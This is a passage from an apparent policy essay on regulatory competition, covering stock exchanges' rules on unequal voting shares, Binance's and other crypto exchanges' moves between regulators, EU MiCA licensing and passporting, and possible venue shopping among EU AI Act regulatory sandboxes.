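Exchanges in different countries then began to compete. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba wanted a group of its senior managers to nominate most of its board, regardless of how many shares they held. Hong Kong was the obvious place for it to list, but the exchange there would not accept this arrangement. According to the law professor John Coffee, cited by Governance Intelligence, the exchange still supported one share, one vote. Alibaba listed in New York instead in September 2014 and sold $25 billion of shares, the largest share sale on record at the time. The 1994 policy did not prevent this, because it exempted companies going public, as well as foreign companies whose home law permitted their arrangements.

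In this case, unlike in the 1980s, a large company did choose another venue because of a voting rule. But Alibaba was a new listing, with no shareholders or trading history on the Hong Kong exchange to lose, so its choice is weak evidence of whether established companies would move.

Hong Kong took more than three years to respond. The exchange drafted a proposal to allow unequal votes in some cases, but dropped it after the Securities and Futures Commission, the city's market regulator, opposed it in 2015. In April 2018 the exchange began allowing unequal votes for new listings by innovative companies worth at least 40 billion Hong Kong dollars (about 5 billion US dollars), or 10 billion if they had a billion in annual revenue. No share could carry more than ten votes, and the extra votes would end if the holder left the board or sold the shares. The smartphone maker Xiaomi listed under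 the new rules that July. Alibaba added a Hong Kong listing in November 2019 and kept the one in New York.

Singapore also began to admit companies with unequal votes in 2018, with a limit of ten votes a share. Bloomberg's *Dual-Class Shares* linked exchanges' reconsideration of unequal votes to growing competition for listings. London followed in December 2021, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the top tier of the market to these companies. It limited the extra votes to twenty a share and to five years after listing. In July 2024 it removed the cap on votes, and also the time limit for shares held by individuals such as founders.

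London's safeguards lasted less than three years. In the 1980s, the NYSE dropped its proposed safeguards before its rule took effect. This pattern suggests that sandbox operators who loosen a conversion rule a little might not stop there. However, competition doesn't fully explain London's case, because British officials also had domestic reasons to revive a shrinking market.

The rules have continued to loosen. In May 2025 Hong Kong made it easier for biotechnology and specialist technology companies to qualify as innovative. The European Union has gone further. A directive adopted in 2024 requires member states, by 5 December 2026, to let companies use multiple-vote shares when they first join certain markets, mainly those for smaller and growing firms, and to add some protection for other shareholders. This is coordination in the opposite direction from the 1994 policy, because it stops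 countries from being too strict.

New York's policy influenced exchanges abroad through its exemption for new listings. Competing exchanges had to match that exemption if they wanted companies like Alibaba, but they had no reason to match the policy's protection of existing shareholders' votes. No body like the SEC supervised all the exchanges involved.

### What shareholders lost or gained

The exchanges responded to one another, but shareholders may not have lost much. In its comments on the NYSE's proposal, the antitrust division of the Department of Justice (1986) argued that there was no substantial evidence of a race to the bottom. If investors valued the NYSE's strict rules, a company's share price should have risen on the news that it would list there, but studies had found no significant rise since 1970. The department also cited research by Megan Partch in which shareholder wealth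 did not appear to change when companies created shares with limited votes.

Neither result is conclusive. According to the NASD, about 95% of over-the-counter companies already followed one share, one vote, so an NYSE listing would have changed little about voting for most of them. Partch's sample was also unusual, because insiders held almost half of the average company's shares beforehand and so would have borne much of any loss themselves, as the department conceded in a footnote. Companies that adopted these plans later in the 1980s to block takeovers might have harmed outside shareholders more.

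Gregg Jarrell, who was the SEC's chief economist at the time of the 1986 hearing, and Annette Poulsen examined 94 companies in *Dual-Class Recapitalizations as Antitakeover Mechanisms* (1988). Share prices fell by an average of about 0.8% when the companies announced plans for shares with unequal votes. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $8 million, which is probably too small for the takeover threat in Winter's argument to prevent.

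More recently, Lel compared the whole market's reaction to several regulatory events. Share prices rose when restrictions on unequal votes became more likely and fell when they became less likely. In the long run, though, banning such shares reduced companies' research output, value and profitability. These findings are hard to reconcile if investors judged every company correctly at the time. Investors may have worried about entrenched managers in general and underestimated how much some research-heavy companies would gain from managers who did not fear a takeover.

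Winter's argument works better for public offerings, where investors can refuse to buy. When the food delivery company Deliveroo listed in London in March 2021 with twenty votes for each of its founder's shares, several large fund managers declined to buy and the shares fell 26% on the first day. Some objected to the founder's control, but others worried about the legal status of Deliveroo's riders, so the fall does not measure the effect of unequal votes alone.

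The 1994 exemption for new listings relies on this kind of protection. An agreement between sandbox operators allowing newcomers to convert without a cap would be harder to justify, because outsiders hurt by a crash have no such protection.

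## Crypto exchanges that moved from country to country

Crypto exchanges do their business online, so they can move abroad to get away from a regulator far more easily than the New York Stock Exchange could. The exchange chooses a regulator and its traders separately choose an exchange, just as a sandbox operator chooses a regulator and deployers choose a sandbox. When an exchange moves, its traders may come under a different regulator without having chosen to.

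### Binance's search for a base

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, opened in July 2017. Its changes of base usually followed a regulator's action.

| Period | Declared base | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | Shanghai or Hong Kong (accounts differ) | – |
| From late 2017 | Hong Kong, with an office in Japan | China's crackdown on exchanges and token sales, September 2017 |
| From March 2018 | Malta | Warnings from Hong Kong and Japan |
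| From about 2020 | None | Malta's statement that Binance had no licence there |
| From January 2026 | Abu Dhabi | Guilty plea in the United States, November 2023 |

Binance was two months old and had little to move when the Chinese crackdown came. By early 2018 it had staff in Japan and was trying to get a licence there. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, said he had withdrawn the staff to avoid a clash with regulators, according to Bloomberg's *The world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange is moving to Malta* (2018). Hong Kong's securities regulator had meanwhile written to Binance and six other exchanges, telling them not to trade tokens that counted as securities.

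On 23 March 2018, Japan's Financial Services Agency publicly warned Binance for operating without registration. The same day, Bloomberg reported that Binance planned to open an office in Malta. Sekiguchi (2018), in *Armed with crypto law, Japan fights lonely battle against unregulated virtual-currency exchanges*, linked the warning to the agency's worry about the gap between Japan's rules and those of other countries, which a recent theft from the exchange Coincheck had exposed.

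Malta's prime minister, Joseph Muscat, welcomed Binance on Twitter and said his country aimed to be a "global trailblazer" in regulating such firms, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Binance Moves to Malta*. Zhao said the government had invited him to review an upcoming bill that favoured crypto businesses. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that firms' moves rarely coincided with governments' efforts to influence them, but in this case they did.

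Yet Binance never got a Maltese licence. In February 2020, after a newspaper called the exchange "Malta-based", the country's financial regulator, the MFSA, replied in a *Public Statement* (2020) that it had not authorised Binance and did not supervise it. According to The Block's *Binance is 'not authorised' to operate in Malta* (2020), Zhao answered that Binance was not headquartered or operated in Malta and that this had "always been the case". Malta's new law would have required Binance to hold a licence and meet its obligations. Binance may have wanted Malta's support without those obligations.

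For the next few years Binance claimed to have no headquarters. Its holding company was in the Cayman Islands, and it declined to say where its main exchange was, according to the 2023 news factbox *Binance, world's top crypto exchange, at center of US investigations*. Japan warned it again in June 2021, The Block reported. In March 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued Binance. Shearman & Sterling's *CFTC Charges Digital Asset Exchange And Its Founder* reports the complaint's allegations that Zhao described the headquarters as wherever he was at the time, and that Binance spread its operations across many countries while "not landing .com anywhere". Operating this way makes it unclear which regulator should supervise an exchange, so the exchange may escape rules altogether, whereas moving to a country with looser rules would only weaken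 them.

### FTX and Coinbase

FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021. Four months earlier, the Hong Kong government had proposed to license all exchanges and limit them to serving professional investors. The Bahamas had passed a law for digital asset businesses in 2020, and its regulator registered FTX's local company. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, praised the Bahamian law and complained about Hong Kong's quarantine rules, so regulation was probably only part of the reason for the move.

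FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 after customers rushed to withdraw their money. *The crypto collapse chronicles* (Sapkota, 2025) puts the shortfall at 8 billion dollars. FTX had passed customers' money to a trading firm Bankman-Fried owned, and an American court sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The Bahamian regulator froze the local company's assets a day before the bankruptcy, too late to protect customers.

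FTX's collapse alone doesn't show that a stricter country would have caught the fraud. A better comparison is between customers of its Japanese subsidiary and its customers elsewhere. Japanese law required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, and the subsidiary's customers could withdraw their money again from February 2023. Most other FTX customers had to wait until 2025 for the first repayments. The Japanese customers may also have benefited because the subsidiary was a small business that FTX had bought only months before.

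Coinbase, the exchange that later started x402, stayed in the United States and sought licences. New York granted it a crypto business licence in January 2017, and it went public in April 2021. It gave up its official headquarters in 2020, when its staff began to work remotely, but this mattered less because it remained an American company under American supervision, and regulators still knew whom to supervise.

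Coinbase stayed in the United States and still faced action from regulators there. In January 2023 it agreed to pay a 50 million dollar penalty to New York's financial regulator over weak controls on money laundering. That June the SEC sued both Binance and Coinbase, as Goodwin's *SEC Sues Binance and Coinbase* (2023) describes, and accused Coinbase of running an unregistered securities exchange. The SEC dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025. Two months before the lawsuit, Coinbase's chief executive had said the company might leave the country if the rules stayed unclear. It didn't leave, but in May 2023 it opened an exchange under a Bermuda licence to sell derivatives to customers outside the United States, which shows that a company can stay in a country and still choose another regulator for part of its business.

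### How investors priced Binance's move

Disli, Abd Rabbo and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptocurrency comovements and crypto exchange movement*, ran an event study of Binance's announcement, looking for a change in prices around that date. Some exchanges issue their own tokens, whose value depends partly on the exchange's prospects. The researchers tested whether Binance's token moved with those of three exchanges they classed as based in Hong Kong or with that of one they classed as based in Malta. They compared daily changes in the tokens' total market value over periods of 7 to 140 days on each side of 23 March 2018.

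In the longest period, before the announcement, a 1% rise in the Hong Kong tokens went with a 0.53% rise in Binance's token. Afterwards the figure was 0.09%, too small to distinguish from zero. For the Maltese token, the figure rose from 0.16% to 0.42%. Bitcoin moves most crypto prices. When Disli and colleagues accounted for it, the weaker link with Hong Kong remained, but the stronger link with Malta was statistically significant only in the seven-day comparison, which uses 14 days of data.

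They attribute the change to Malta's favourable rules and warn that tight regulation will drive participants offshore. Their study can't support conclusions that strong, because it covers one move, uses one token to represent Malta, and measures prices rather than where people traded. They also assume that Binance moved after Malta had passed its law, but Bloomberg was still describing an upcoming bill on the day of the announcement. And if Zhao was right that Binance never operated in Malta, investors were reacting to a plan, or to something else that happened in the same months.

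### Whether new rules moved trading

*The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (Feinstein and Werbach, 2021) tested the common warning that regulation drives trading abroad. Feinstein and Werbach collected dozens of major government actions in Japan, China, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States, including new rules, enforcement cases and court decisions. They used Bitcoin and Ethereum trading records from 56 exchanges to check whether trading on exchanges in the affected country was unusually high or low just after each action (method described in *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?*, The Regulatory Review, 2020).

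Hundreds of versions of the test showed almost no sign that trading entered or left a country, and global trading volume did not respond to regulation either. *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) points out that crypto traders can switch countries easily, and argues that if regulation doesn't drive even them away, it may have still less effect on businesses that are harder to move.

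But the estimates are imprecise. For 23 American actions, some ranges of plausible effects ran from a complete halt in trading to more than a doubling. A range that wide would include even the 60% departure rate in the sandbox game. Feinstein and Werbach acknowledge that null results allow only limited conclusions and that outright bans have affected trading in a few countries. The study also looks for abrupt changes, so it could miss traders who left gradually or before an expected rule took effect.

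### Why firms moved and trading didn't

Exchanges can move in response to regulation even when trading does not, because the rules affect exchanges and traders differently. For example, a trader in Osaka who used Binance in February 2018 could still open the same website and trade with the same people in April, after the warning from Japan's regulator and the Malta announcement. The regulator had threatened Binance with criminal charges but had given its customers little reason to leave.

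China's crackdown in 2017 drove crypto exchanges out, and in 2021 it banned cryptocurrencies. Yet many of Binance's Chinese customers kept using it after it left. Users in China traded $90 billion on Binance in a single month, about 20% of its worldwide volume, according to Caproasia's *Crypto Exchange Binance Users Traded $90 Billion in China in 1 Month* (2023). A study of trading on exchanges located in China would have missed this trading.

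Traders also have reason to prefer a large exchange wherever it is based, because it is easier to find someone to trade with. A new rule may not change their costs enough to outweigh that advantage, but the same rule can require an exchange to apply for a licence, check every customer's identity or drop profitable products.

The choice of coins may matter too, because Feinstein and Werbach studied the two largest cryptocurrencies, which trade almost everywhere. They note that many projects selling new tokens registered outside the United States because American regulators might treat the tokens as securities, and that exchanges serving Americans sometimes declined to list such tokens. Trade may have moved most in the smaller markets for these tokens, where the rules determined whether a customer could buy at all.

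### Price gaps between countries

Differences in Bitcoin's price between countries suggest that traders can't move as easily as Feinstein and Werbach's argument assumes. From December 2017 to February 2018, Bitcoin cost about 15% more in South Korea than in the United States. The gap should soon have closed if anyone could have bought Bitcoin in the United States, sold it in South Korea and brought the money home, but limits on moving money across borders helped keep it open.

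Tang and Zhang (2021), in *Regulation, Tax, and Cryptocurrency Pricing*, examined price differences between countries using daily Bitcoin prices from 2017 to 2020 on 18 exchanges with servers in 12 countries. Regulation, limits on cross-border payments and economic conditions together explained about 59% of the variation in price between countries. Payment limits and economic conditions alone explained about 45%. Prices were higher where regulators had said clearly whether they regarded cryptocurrencies as money. They were lower where income tax on crypto was heavier and where exchanges had to follow anti-money-laundering laws, perhaps because those laws reduced demand from criminals. Tang and Zhang found similar effects when they compared prices before and after countries changed their policies.

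This makes it more likely that rules affect traders, but a price gap doesn't show that anyone moved. The gap may even exist because traders could not move. Tang and Zhang also placed each exchange in the country that hosted its server, which might not be where its managers worked or its customers lived.

In March 2017, Bitcoin fell 16% within five minutes after the SEC rejected a proposed fund that would have let people invest in it through an ordinary stock exchange, according to VoxEU's *Regulating cryptocurrencies*. Such a fall can happen worldwide without any trader changing exchanges. *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* (Auer and Claessens, 2020) concludes from price reactions like this that crypto markets depend on regulated financial institutions and remain divided along national lines. A sandbox that relies on banks to pay its deployers would also depend on regulated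 institutions.

### Which exchanges survived

Moving to a looser country might help an exchange survive, even if its customers end up worse off. Sapkota collected data on 845 exchanges up to February 2023, of which 366 had failed. His logit and probit models, which estimate how an exchange's features change its probability of failure, classified about 81% of the exchanges correctly. Failure was more likely among exchanges in countries with high transparency scores and among those that accepted American customers.

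ScienceBlog's *Want Your Crypto Exchange to Survive?* turned this into advice not to target Americans. But regulators can cause the failures. Sapkota's examples include BTC-e, which closed in 2017 after American authorities accused it of money laundering, and BTC-China, which closed during the Chinese crackdown. Exchanges in lightly supervised countries may also keep a website running with little or no trading. In April 2023 the tracking site CoinMarketCap listed 609 exchanges, but only 237 had handled at least one dollar of trade in the previous day.

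Centralised exchanges, which hold their customers' assets, were also more likely to fail than decentralised ones, where users keep control of their own. Withdrawal fees, which are similar to a conversion rule, were about 1.5 times as high at exchanges that failed as at those that survived, according to ScienceBlog. High fees may have driven customers away, but exchanges that were already running short of money also had a reason to raise them.

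The study counts each exchange once, so FTX's failure counts as much as that of an exchange with a handful of users. Binance was still operating in February 2023 and had not yet pleaded guilty. The results therefore describe an exchange's odds of failing, and are of little use for judging how much traders lost or whether moving to another country helped.

### The country Binance could not afford to lose

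American law requires a foreign firm that transmits money to register if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces rules against money laundering, found in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) that Binance met this test and that its main exchange had served more than a million American users without registering. In October 2020, a single American customer accounted for 12% of all trading on the exchange. American users brought in 15% to 20% of its transaction fees at times, revenue that Binance would have lost by actually blocking them.

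In 2019 Binance opened Binance.us, a separate, registered exchange with fewer products. FinCEN describes this as part of a scheme to draw regulators' attention there while the most lucrative American customers stayed on the main site. Binance staff told some large clients how to change their identity records and hide their location. Customers in its programme for heavy traders provided between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading revenue that year, so it had an obvious reason to exempt them privately from its own ban, as a sandbox operator might exempt its largest deployers from a cap. (Binance admitted the facts in its plea agreement and neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.)

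When the CFTC sued Binance in March 2023, the agency's chairman said that "no location, or claimed lack of location" would stop it from protecting American investors (Fortune, 2023). In November Binance pleaded guilty to federal charges. JD Supra puts the total penalty at 4.3 billion dollars, made up of a 2.5 billion forfeiture and a 1.8 billion fine. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and had to resign, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Understanding the DOJ's Groundbreaking $4.3B Settlement with Foreign Cryptocurrency Exchange Binance.com* (2023). FinCEN also required a five-year monitor and Binance's "complete exit from the United States".

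The warnings from Japan and Malta had affected Binance much less. It could withdraw its staff from Japan and go on serving Japanese customers online, and it had little to lose in Malta. In the United States it had large customers and more than 100 employees. It also offered a dollar stablecoin through an American partner, with more than $23 billion in circulation in November 2022. Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to enter his plea. This suggests he thought his business needed a settlement.

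Binance later chose another regulator. In December 2025 the authority that supervises Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own commercial law, licensed Binance's main exchange, which began operating under the licences the next month. Zhao's successor, Richard Teng, once ran that authority. Binance also applied for a European Union licence in 2026. It is still shopping for a regulator, but among places whose licences other countries are likely to respect.

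The American case ended more than six years after Binance opened, and the delay makes it a weaker deterrent. By 2022 Binance handled roughly 60% of ordinary trading on centralised exchanges. A young sandbox operator with a 30% chance of closing each year, as in the earlier example, has only about a one in eight chance of lasting six years. It might reasonably ignore a penalty that far off, especially if loose rules improve its chances of surviving the first year.

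Enforcement did not keep all suspicious money out either. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that in July 2025 the Cambodian firm Huione Group was still sending about a million dollars a day to accounts at Binance. US authorities had named Huione a major money laundering concern two months earlier, and Binance was already under its monitor. President Trump pardoned Zhao that October. An exchange or sandbox operator weighing the risk of breaking American rules now has to estimate how long a case would take and whether a later government would undo part of the punishment.

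## Crypto licensing in the European Union under one rulebook

Crypto firms that moved from country to country were partly looking for weaker rules. The European Union tried to remove that reason for moving within its borders with the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which sets the same rules in all 27 member states. But national authorities still grant the licences, and a licence from one of them lets a firm serve the whole Union, a right called passporting. Firms can therefore still look for an authority that applies the rules quickly or leniently.

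### How the licence works

MiCA's rules for exchanges and other crypto service providers took effect on 30 December 2024. A provider needs minimum capital of 50,000 to 150,000 euros, depending on its services, and must keep customers' assets separate from its own. It must have a registered office in a member state where it does at least part of its business, and it must be managed from inside the EU. A firm that claims to have no headquarters, as Binance did for years, can't get a licence on that basis.

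The provider applies to the authority in the country where it has its registered office. The authority has 25 working days to check that the application is complete and 40 more to decide, and it can pause its review for up to 20 working days by asking for more information. A licensed provider then sends this home authority a list of the other countries it wants to serve, and can start there within 15 days. It does not need approval from the authorities in those countries. If one of them suspects a breach, it must first raise the matter with the home authority, and can act alone only if the problem continues.

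Crypto firms from outside the EU must meet its rules to sell there, just as carmakers must meet California's standards to sell cars in California. An exchange in Singapore needs an EU licence to serve customers in France, and moving its headquarters would not change that. The main exception covers customers who approach a foreign firm entirely on their own initiative, and the firm may not advertise to them.

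Firms already operating legally under national rules could continue during a transition period. Hogan Lovells notes that each member state could shorten it. The Netherlands, for example, allowed six months and France the full eighteen, so countries still offered different terms for a while under a common rulebook. The last transitions ended on 1 July 2026. A week earlier, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national authorities, had told firms without a licence to wind down their EU business in an orderly way, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA issues a public statement reminding unauthorised CASPs of MiCA transitional period* (2026).

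### Competition over speed and strictness

Two authorities can apply the same text very differently. MiCA requires sound governance and a credible business plan, but an official has to judge whether a particular firm has them. One authority might make the firm fix a weakness before it gets a licence, while another might accept a promise to fix it later. These differences don't appear in the regulation, though applicants' lawyers probably hear about them from earlier applicants.

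A fast licensing decision can be worth a lot to an applicant. Suppose an exchange earns 2 million euros a month in countries where it already has national registrations, and expects to earn another 3 million in the rest of the EU. During the transition, getting a licence three months sooner would have brought it an extra 9 million euros. After the transition, it would have lost all 5 million for each month without a licence. An authority can legitimately decide faster by hiring more staff, so a quick decision isn't evidence of carelessness.

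The country that grants the licence gets the fees, the jobs and some tax, but most of the firm's customers may live elsewhere. Malta has about 570,000 of the EU's 450 million people, so if a Maltese-licensed exchange had customers spread evenly across the EU, only about one in 800 would live in Malta. For an exchange licensed in Germany, almost one in five would live in Germany. A small country therefore bears very little of the direct harm from a bad licensing decision. Its regulator still risks its reputation, which matters because firms gain less from a licence that other countries distrust.

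### ESMA's review of a Maltese licence

In April 2025 ESMA began a fast-track review of how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed an unnamed crypto firm. The review, published that July, rated the MFSA in three areas. *ESMA Peer Review Finds Malta's MFSA Rushed Crypto Firm Authorisation Under MiCA* (Low, 2025) quotes the review's main findings.

| What ESMA assessed | Rating |
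|---|---|
| Staff, expertise and organisation | Fully meets expectations |
| Supervision after the licence | Largely meets expectations |
| The decision to grant the licence | Partially meets expectations |

The reviewers found that "several material issues remained unresolved at the time of the authorisation". The MFSA had not properly assessed the firm's plans to grow and take on customers, its conflicts of interest, its governance, or the risks in its computer systems and its storage of customers' assets. Some problems from earlier enforcement cases against the firm were still outstanding, and other cases were still open. The reviewers asked why the authority had not made the firm correct the main weaknesses before the licence took effect. CoinGeek quotes them as saying the process "should have been more thorough".

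An authority has the most influence over a firm while the firm is waiting for a licence. After granting the licence, the authority would have to fine the firm or restrict its business to get changes it could have asked for earlier, and the firm may already be serving customers in 27 countries.

In its reply, the MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and said the authority was largely meeting expectations. Its press release left out the lowest rating. Malta had regulated crypto firms since 2018 under a law similar to MiCA, and the authority said this experience had made its licensing efficient. Its chief executive, Kenneth Farrugia, hoped the review would give "further confidence to those considering licensing in Malta". The authority was therefore also advertising for applicants as it answered criticism of its licensing, though it promised to adopt ESMA's recommendations.

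The MFSA, which licenses more than 2,000 financial firms of all kinds, also reported more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and 926,485 euros in penalties for 2024. The penalties average about 6,900 euros per action, but many of the actions probably carried no fine, and the MFSA says it prefers to make firms correct their mistakes. Small fines are compatible with good supervision, but they might also appeal to a firm with a record of breaking rules.

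The MFSA already knew the firm, which can explain why Malta licensed it quickly but not why problems were left unresolved. Some of what the MFSA knew concerned enforcement cases that were still open. This is the best evidence that the common rulebook left room for lenient treatment, but it covers only one licence. ESMA did not examine comparable decisions in other countries, so its review can't show whether Malta was more lenient than they were.

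### Where the licences cluster

By mid-2025 Germany had granted 12 licences, the Netherlands 11 and Malta five, according to CoinGeek. Adjusting for population changes the order.

| | Licences, mid-2025 | Population, millions | Licences per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 | 84 | 0.1 |
| Netherlands | 11 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Malta | 5 | 0.57 | 8.8 |

Malta had about 60 times as many licences per person as Germany, and it had granted some of them quickly. CoinGeek reports that Malta licensed the exchange OKX on 27 January 2025, four weeks after the rules took effect. A senior regulatory official told Reuters that summer that it was hard to see how such a small country could check so many applicants properly in that time.

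Familiarity is one possible reason for the cluster. MiCA let countries use a simplified procedure for firms they had already authorised under national law, and Malta had been authorising firms for years. A firm with staff and lawyers in Malta would probably apply there even if every authority were equally strict. An applicant might also choose Malta for its use of English or its tax system.

The Dutch figure probably reflects the country's transition period instead. The Netherlands had shortened it to six months, so firms there needed a licence by mid-2025, while firms in France could wait another year. Many of the early Dutch licences may therefore have gone to firms that had always been based there, and their number is weak evidence of whether the Dutch authority was quick or lenient.

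Licence counts also treat a small broker and a global exchange alike. If Germany's 12 licences went mostly to German firms with German customers, they would be little evidence of venue shopping. Malta's few licences could matter more if their holders serve millions of people in other countries. A better measure would be the share of licensed firms' customers who live outside the licensing country, alongside the number of applications that its authority refused. Applications withdrawn before a refusal, as Binance's was in Greece, would also have to be counted.

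### Binance applies in Greece

Binance confirmed on 23 January 2026 that it had applied to Greece's Hellenic Capital Market Commission, according to The Paypers (2026). Richard Teng, its co-chief executive, said in February that Greece's workforce and security gave it an advantage over larger financial centres. These may have been his real reasons. Binance may also have expected an easier review there, though it never had to say so. The outcome does not suggest that Greece was lenient.

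On 16 June, two people familiar with Binance's licence application said Greece was about to reject it, according to *Exclusive-Binance set to lose permission to operate in EU, sources say* by Papadimas, O'Donnell and Howcroft. Binance responded that it understood the Greek authority had finished its review and found it compliant. The company had been working with regulators for 18 months and warned that licensing delays could push business out of the EU. It withdrew the application on 24 June, a week before the transition period ended.

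Howcroft, O'Donnell and Canepa interviewed Gillian Lynch, who runs Binance's European business, for *Exclusive-Binance vows to stay in Europe despite licence setback*. She said Binance had contacted four or five regulators but applied only to Greece, and that it did not know why it had failed. Two people with knowledge of the process said Binance had also met resistance in Ireland and Latvia. Officials were worried about its money-laundering penalties, its complicated structure and what they saw as a willingness to take risks. Binance disputed part of this account, saying it had not dealt with the Irish central bank for years. It also said it now employed about 1,500 people in compliance.

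One of the sources said that the authorities in Ireland, Latvia and Greece had coordinated closely to treat Binance consistently, but none of the three confirmed this. The Greek regulator has denied a press report that the president of the European Central Bank intervened in the case.

Coordination matters because passporting lets a firm operate across the EU with one authority's approval. Suppose each of the 27 authorities independently had a 5% chance of licensing an unfit firm. The firm would have a 23% chance of being licensed if it approached five of them and a 75% chance if it approached all 27. If the authorities shared what they knew and reached one view, the chance would stay near 5% however many the firm approached.

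The same coordination can shut a sound firm out of the whole EU. If each authority had a 20% chance of wrongly refusing such a firm and decided independently, three applications would all fail less than 1% of the time. If the authorities shared one view, the firm would have a 20% chance of being excluded throughout the EU. Binance says it met MiCA's requirements, and no authority has published its reasons for disagreeing.

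Binance is also an unusual applicant, because its size and its founder's conviction would have drawn attention to any authority that licensed it. A little-known firm with similar weaknesses might not have prompted three authorities to consult each other. The Maltese and Greek cases are therefore compatible, since a common rulebook can stop a notorious firm from venue shopping successfully while a lesser-known one still gets an early licence.

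### Binance without a licence

In July, Teng told Reuters that Binance was in close talks with regulators that had invited it to apply, but he would not name them. If an EU authority invited a firm that had just failed in Greece, that would be a sign of competition between authorities. But only Binance has made the claim, and it had a reason to reassure its customers.

Binance still had customers in the EU that autumn. *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (Euronews, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that European regulators were questioning Binance's use of a narrow legal exemption to serve these customers without a licence. The exemption is probably the one for customers who approach a foreign firm themselves. It would be hard to apply to Binance, which had spent years attracting Europeans. They downloaded its app more than 4 million times in 2025. ESMA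 told Euronews that enforcement was a matter for national authorities.

Binance then told customers in France, Spain, Italy and Poland that their accounts would close on 31 December 2026, according to The Paypers' *Binance to close EU accounts as MiCA transition ends* (2026). They could withdraw their money but not deposit more. Binance had run locally registered businesses in all four countries. Customers in Portugal, where it had none, had not received the same notices, although the wider EU restrictions applied to them too. A local business may make a firm easier to control, because the authority has a registration to cancel and a company to pursue. France's registration of Binance lapsed automatically on 2 July, along with those of more than 50 other providers that had no licence.

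Binance also planned to charge customers who stayed 0.025% of their remaining balance or 10 USDC, whichever was higher, at the end of November and again in late December. A customer with 1,000 dollars would lose 1% each time, while one with a million would lose 0.025%. Most of these customers had never chosen Greece as Binance's regulator, yet they had to move because its application there failed. They could go to a licensed exchange or keep their crypto in a wallet of their own, which no MiCA authority supervises.

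By late November 2026 Binance still had no EU licence. It said that a new application was progressing, according to Clubic's *Binance prépare son retrait de l'UE*, which also mentions June press reports of talks with the French regulator, the AMF. The new application won't be any easier, because in late October hackers stole 6.3 billion dollars from Binance's wallets and the company suspended withdrawals for several days. An authority that might have licensed Binance in September now has to consider how well the exchange protects customers' assets.

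The threat that crypto businesses would leave the EU had little visible effect on the authorities. Binance wanted access to European customers, which it could not have gained by moving elsewhere. A sandbox operator that controls access to valuable buyers would be in a similar position if a deployer threatened to leave, but one with few buyers would have to take the threat more seriously.

### Whether ESMA should supervise instead

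On 15 September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian authorities called for ESMA to supervise the most significant crypto providers directly, as Harneys' *European authorities advocate for a stronger MiCA framework* (2025) describes. They had seen large differences in how countries supervised these firms during MiCA's first months. France's AMF said at the time that it might refuse to honour a licence from another country, although it admitted this would be legally difficult and bad for the single market. That threat countered a race to the bottom by reducing the value of a licence from an authority that others distrusted.

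MiCA classes a provider as significant if it has at least 15 million active users in the EU. The national authority still supervises such a firm but must report on it to ESMA. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed transferring the supervision of crypto providers to ESMA, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council would need to approve. In the meantime, national authorities remain responsible for licences and enforcement, as ESMA confirmed to Euronews in October 2026.

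A single supervisor would end venue shopping inside the EU, since every firm would face the same officials. It would also stop small countries from deciding for everyone else, because ESMA answers to the whole Union. Countries would lose some freedom, as in the models by Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, but less here because MiCA has already made the rules uniform. They would give up their discretion in applying those rules, which causes both problems.

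The case against supervision by ESMA is partly practical. National authorities have spent years recruiting specialists and getting to know their firms, and ESMA's own review gave Malta's staff and expertise its highest rating. ESMA would have to build or borrow the same expertise while licensed firms kept trading. A small provider that serves only its home market may also find it easier to deal with a nearby authority that works in its language. Supervising only the largest providers at EU level would avoid that problem, but smaller firms could still shop among national authorities, including firms that plan to grow quickly once they have a passport.

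A central authority could also make a mistake that no other authority could correct. If ESMA wrongly refused a firm, the firm would have nowhere else in the EU to apply. Large firms would have only one supervisor to lobby, and if ESMA became too close to the largest exchanges, no stricter authority would remain to object. But the authorities already came close to a common decision on Binance, and they reached it in private. A formal ESMA decision would at least give the firm reasons it could challenge in court.

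Countries that earn money from licensing have their own reason to oppose a change in who supervises crypto firms. This helps explain why it is harder to agree on the supervisor than on the rules, though it doesn't make those countries' arguments wrong. All 27 countries could accept a uniform text while expecting to apply it in their own way.

### Shopping among AI regulatory sandboxes

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility similarly for AI regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing schemes. EU law sets the common terms, and national authorities run the sandboxes. The Act as adopted in 2024 required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others, but the EU has since postponed that deadline.

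A developer that joins agrees on a testing plan with the authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaking the Act during the test, although it remains liable for harm to other people. At the end, the authority writes a report on what the developer did and learned. Officials who later check the system must take that report positively into account. Participation has the same legal effect throughout the EU, so a good report from one country is useful in the others.

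Researchers have warned that developers may shop among authorities, perhaps for one that asks less of them or writes more favourable reports. The gains would be smaller than under MiCA, where a lenient licence can give an exchange access to 27 countries. Joining a sandbox is voluntary, and a lenient report saves a developer some time but does not replace the checks that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Each country's authorities can also act against a dangerous system on their own market, whichever country hosted the test.

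Developers also have good reasons to stay close to home. Small firms, which get priority access under the Act, may want advice in their own language from officials they will deal with later. Some developers may go abroad because another country's authority knows more about a field such as medical software. That choice is closer to Tiebout's sorting than to a race.

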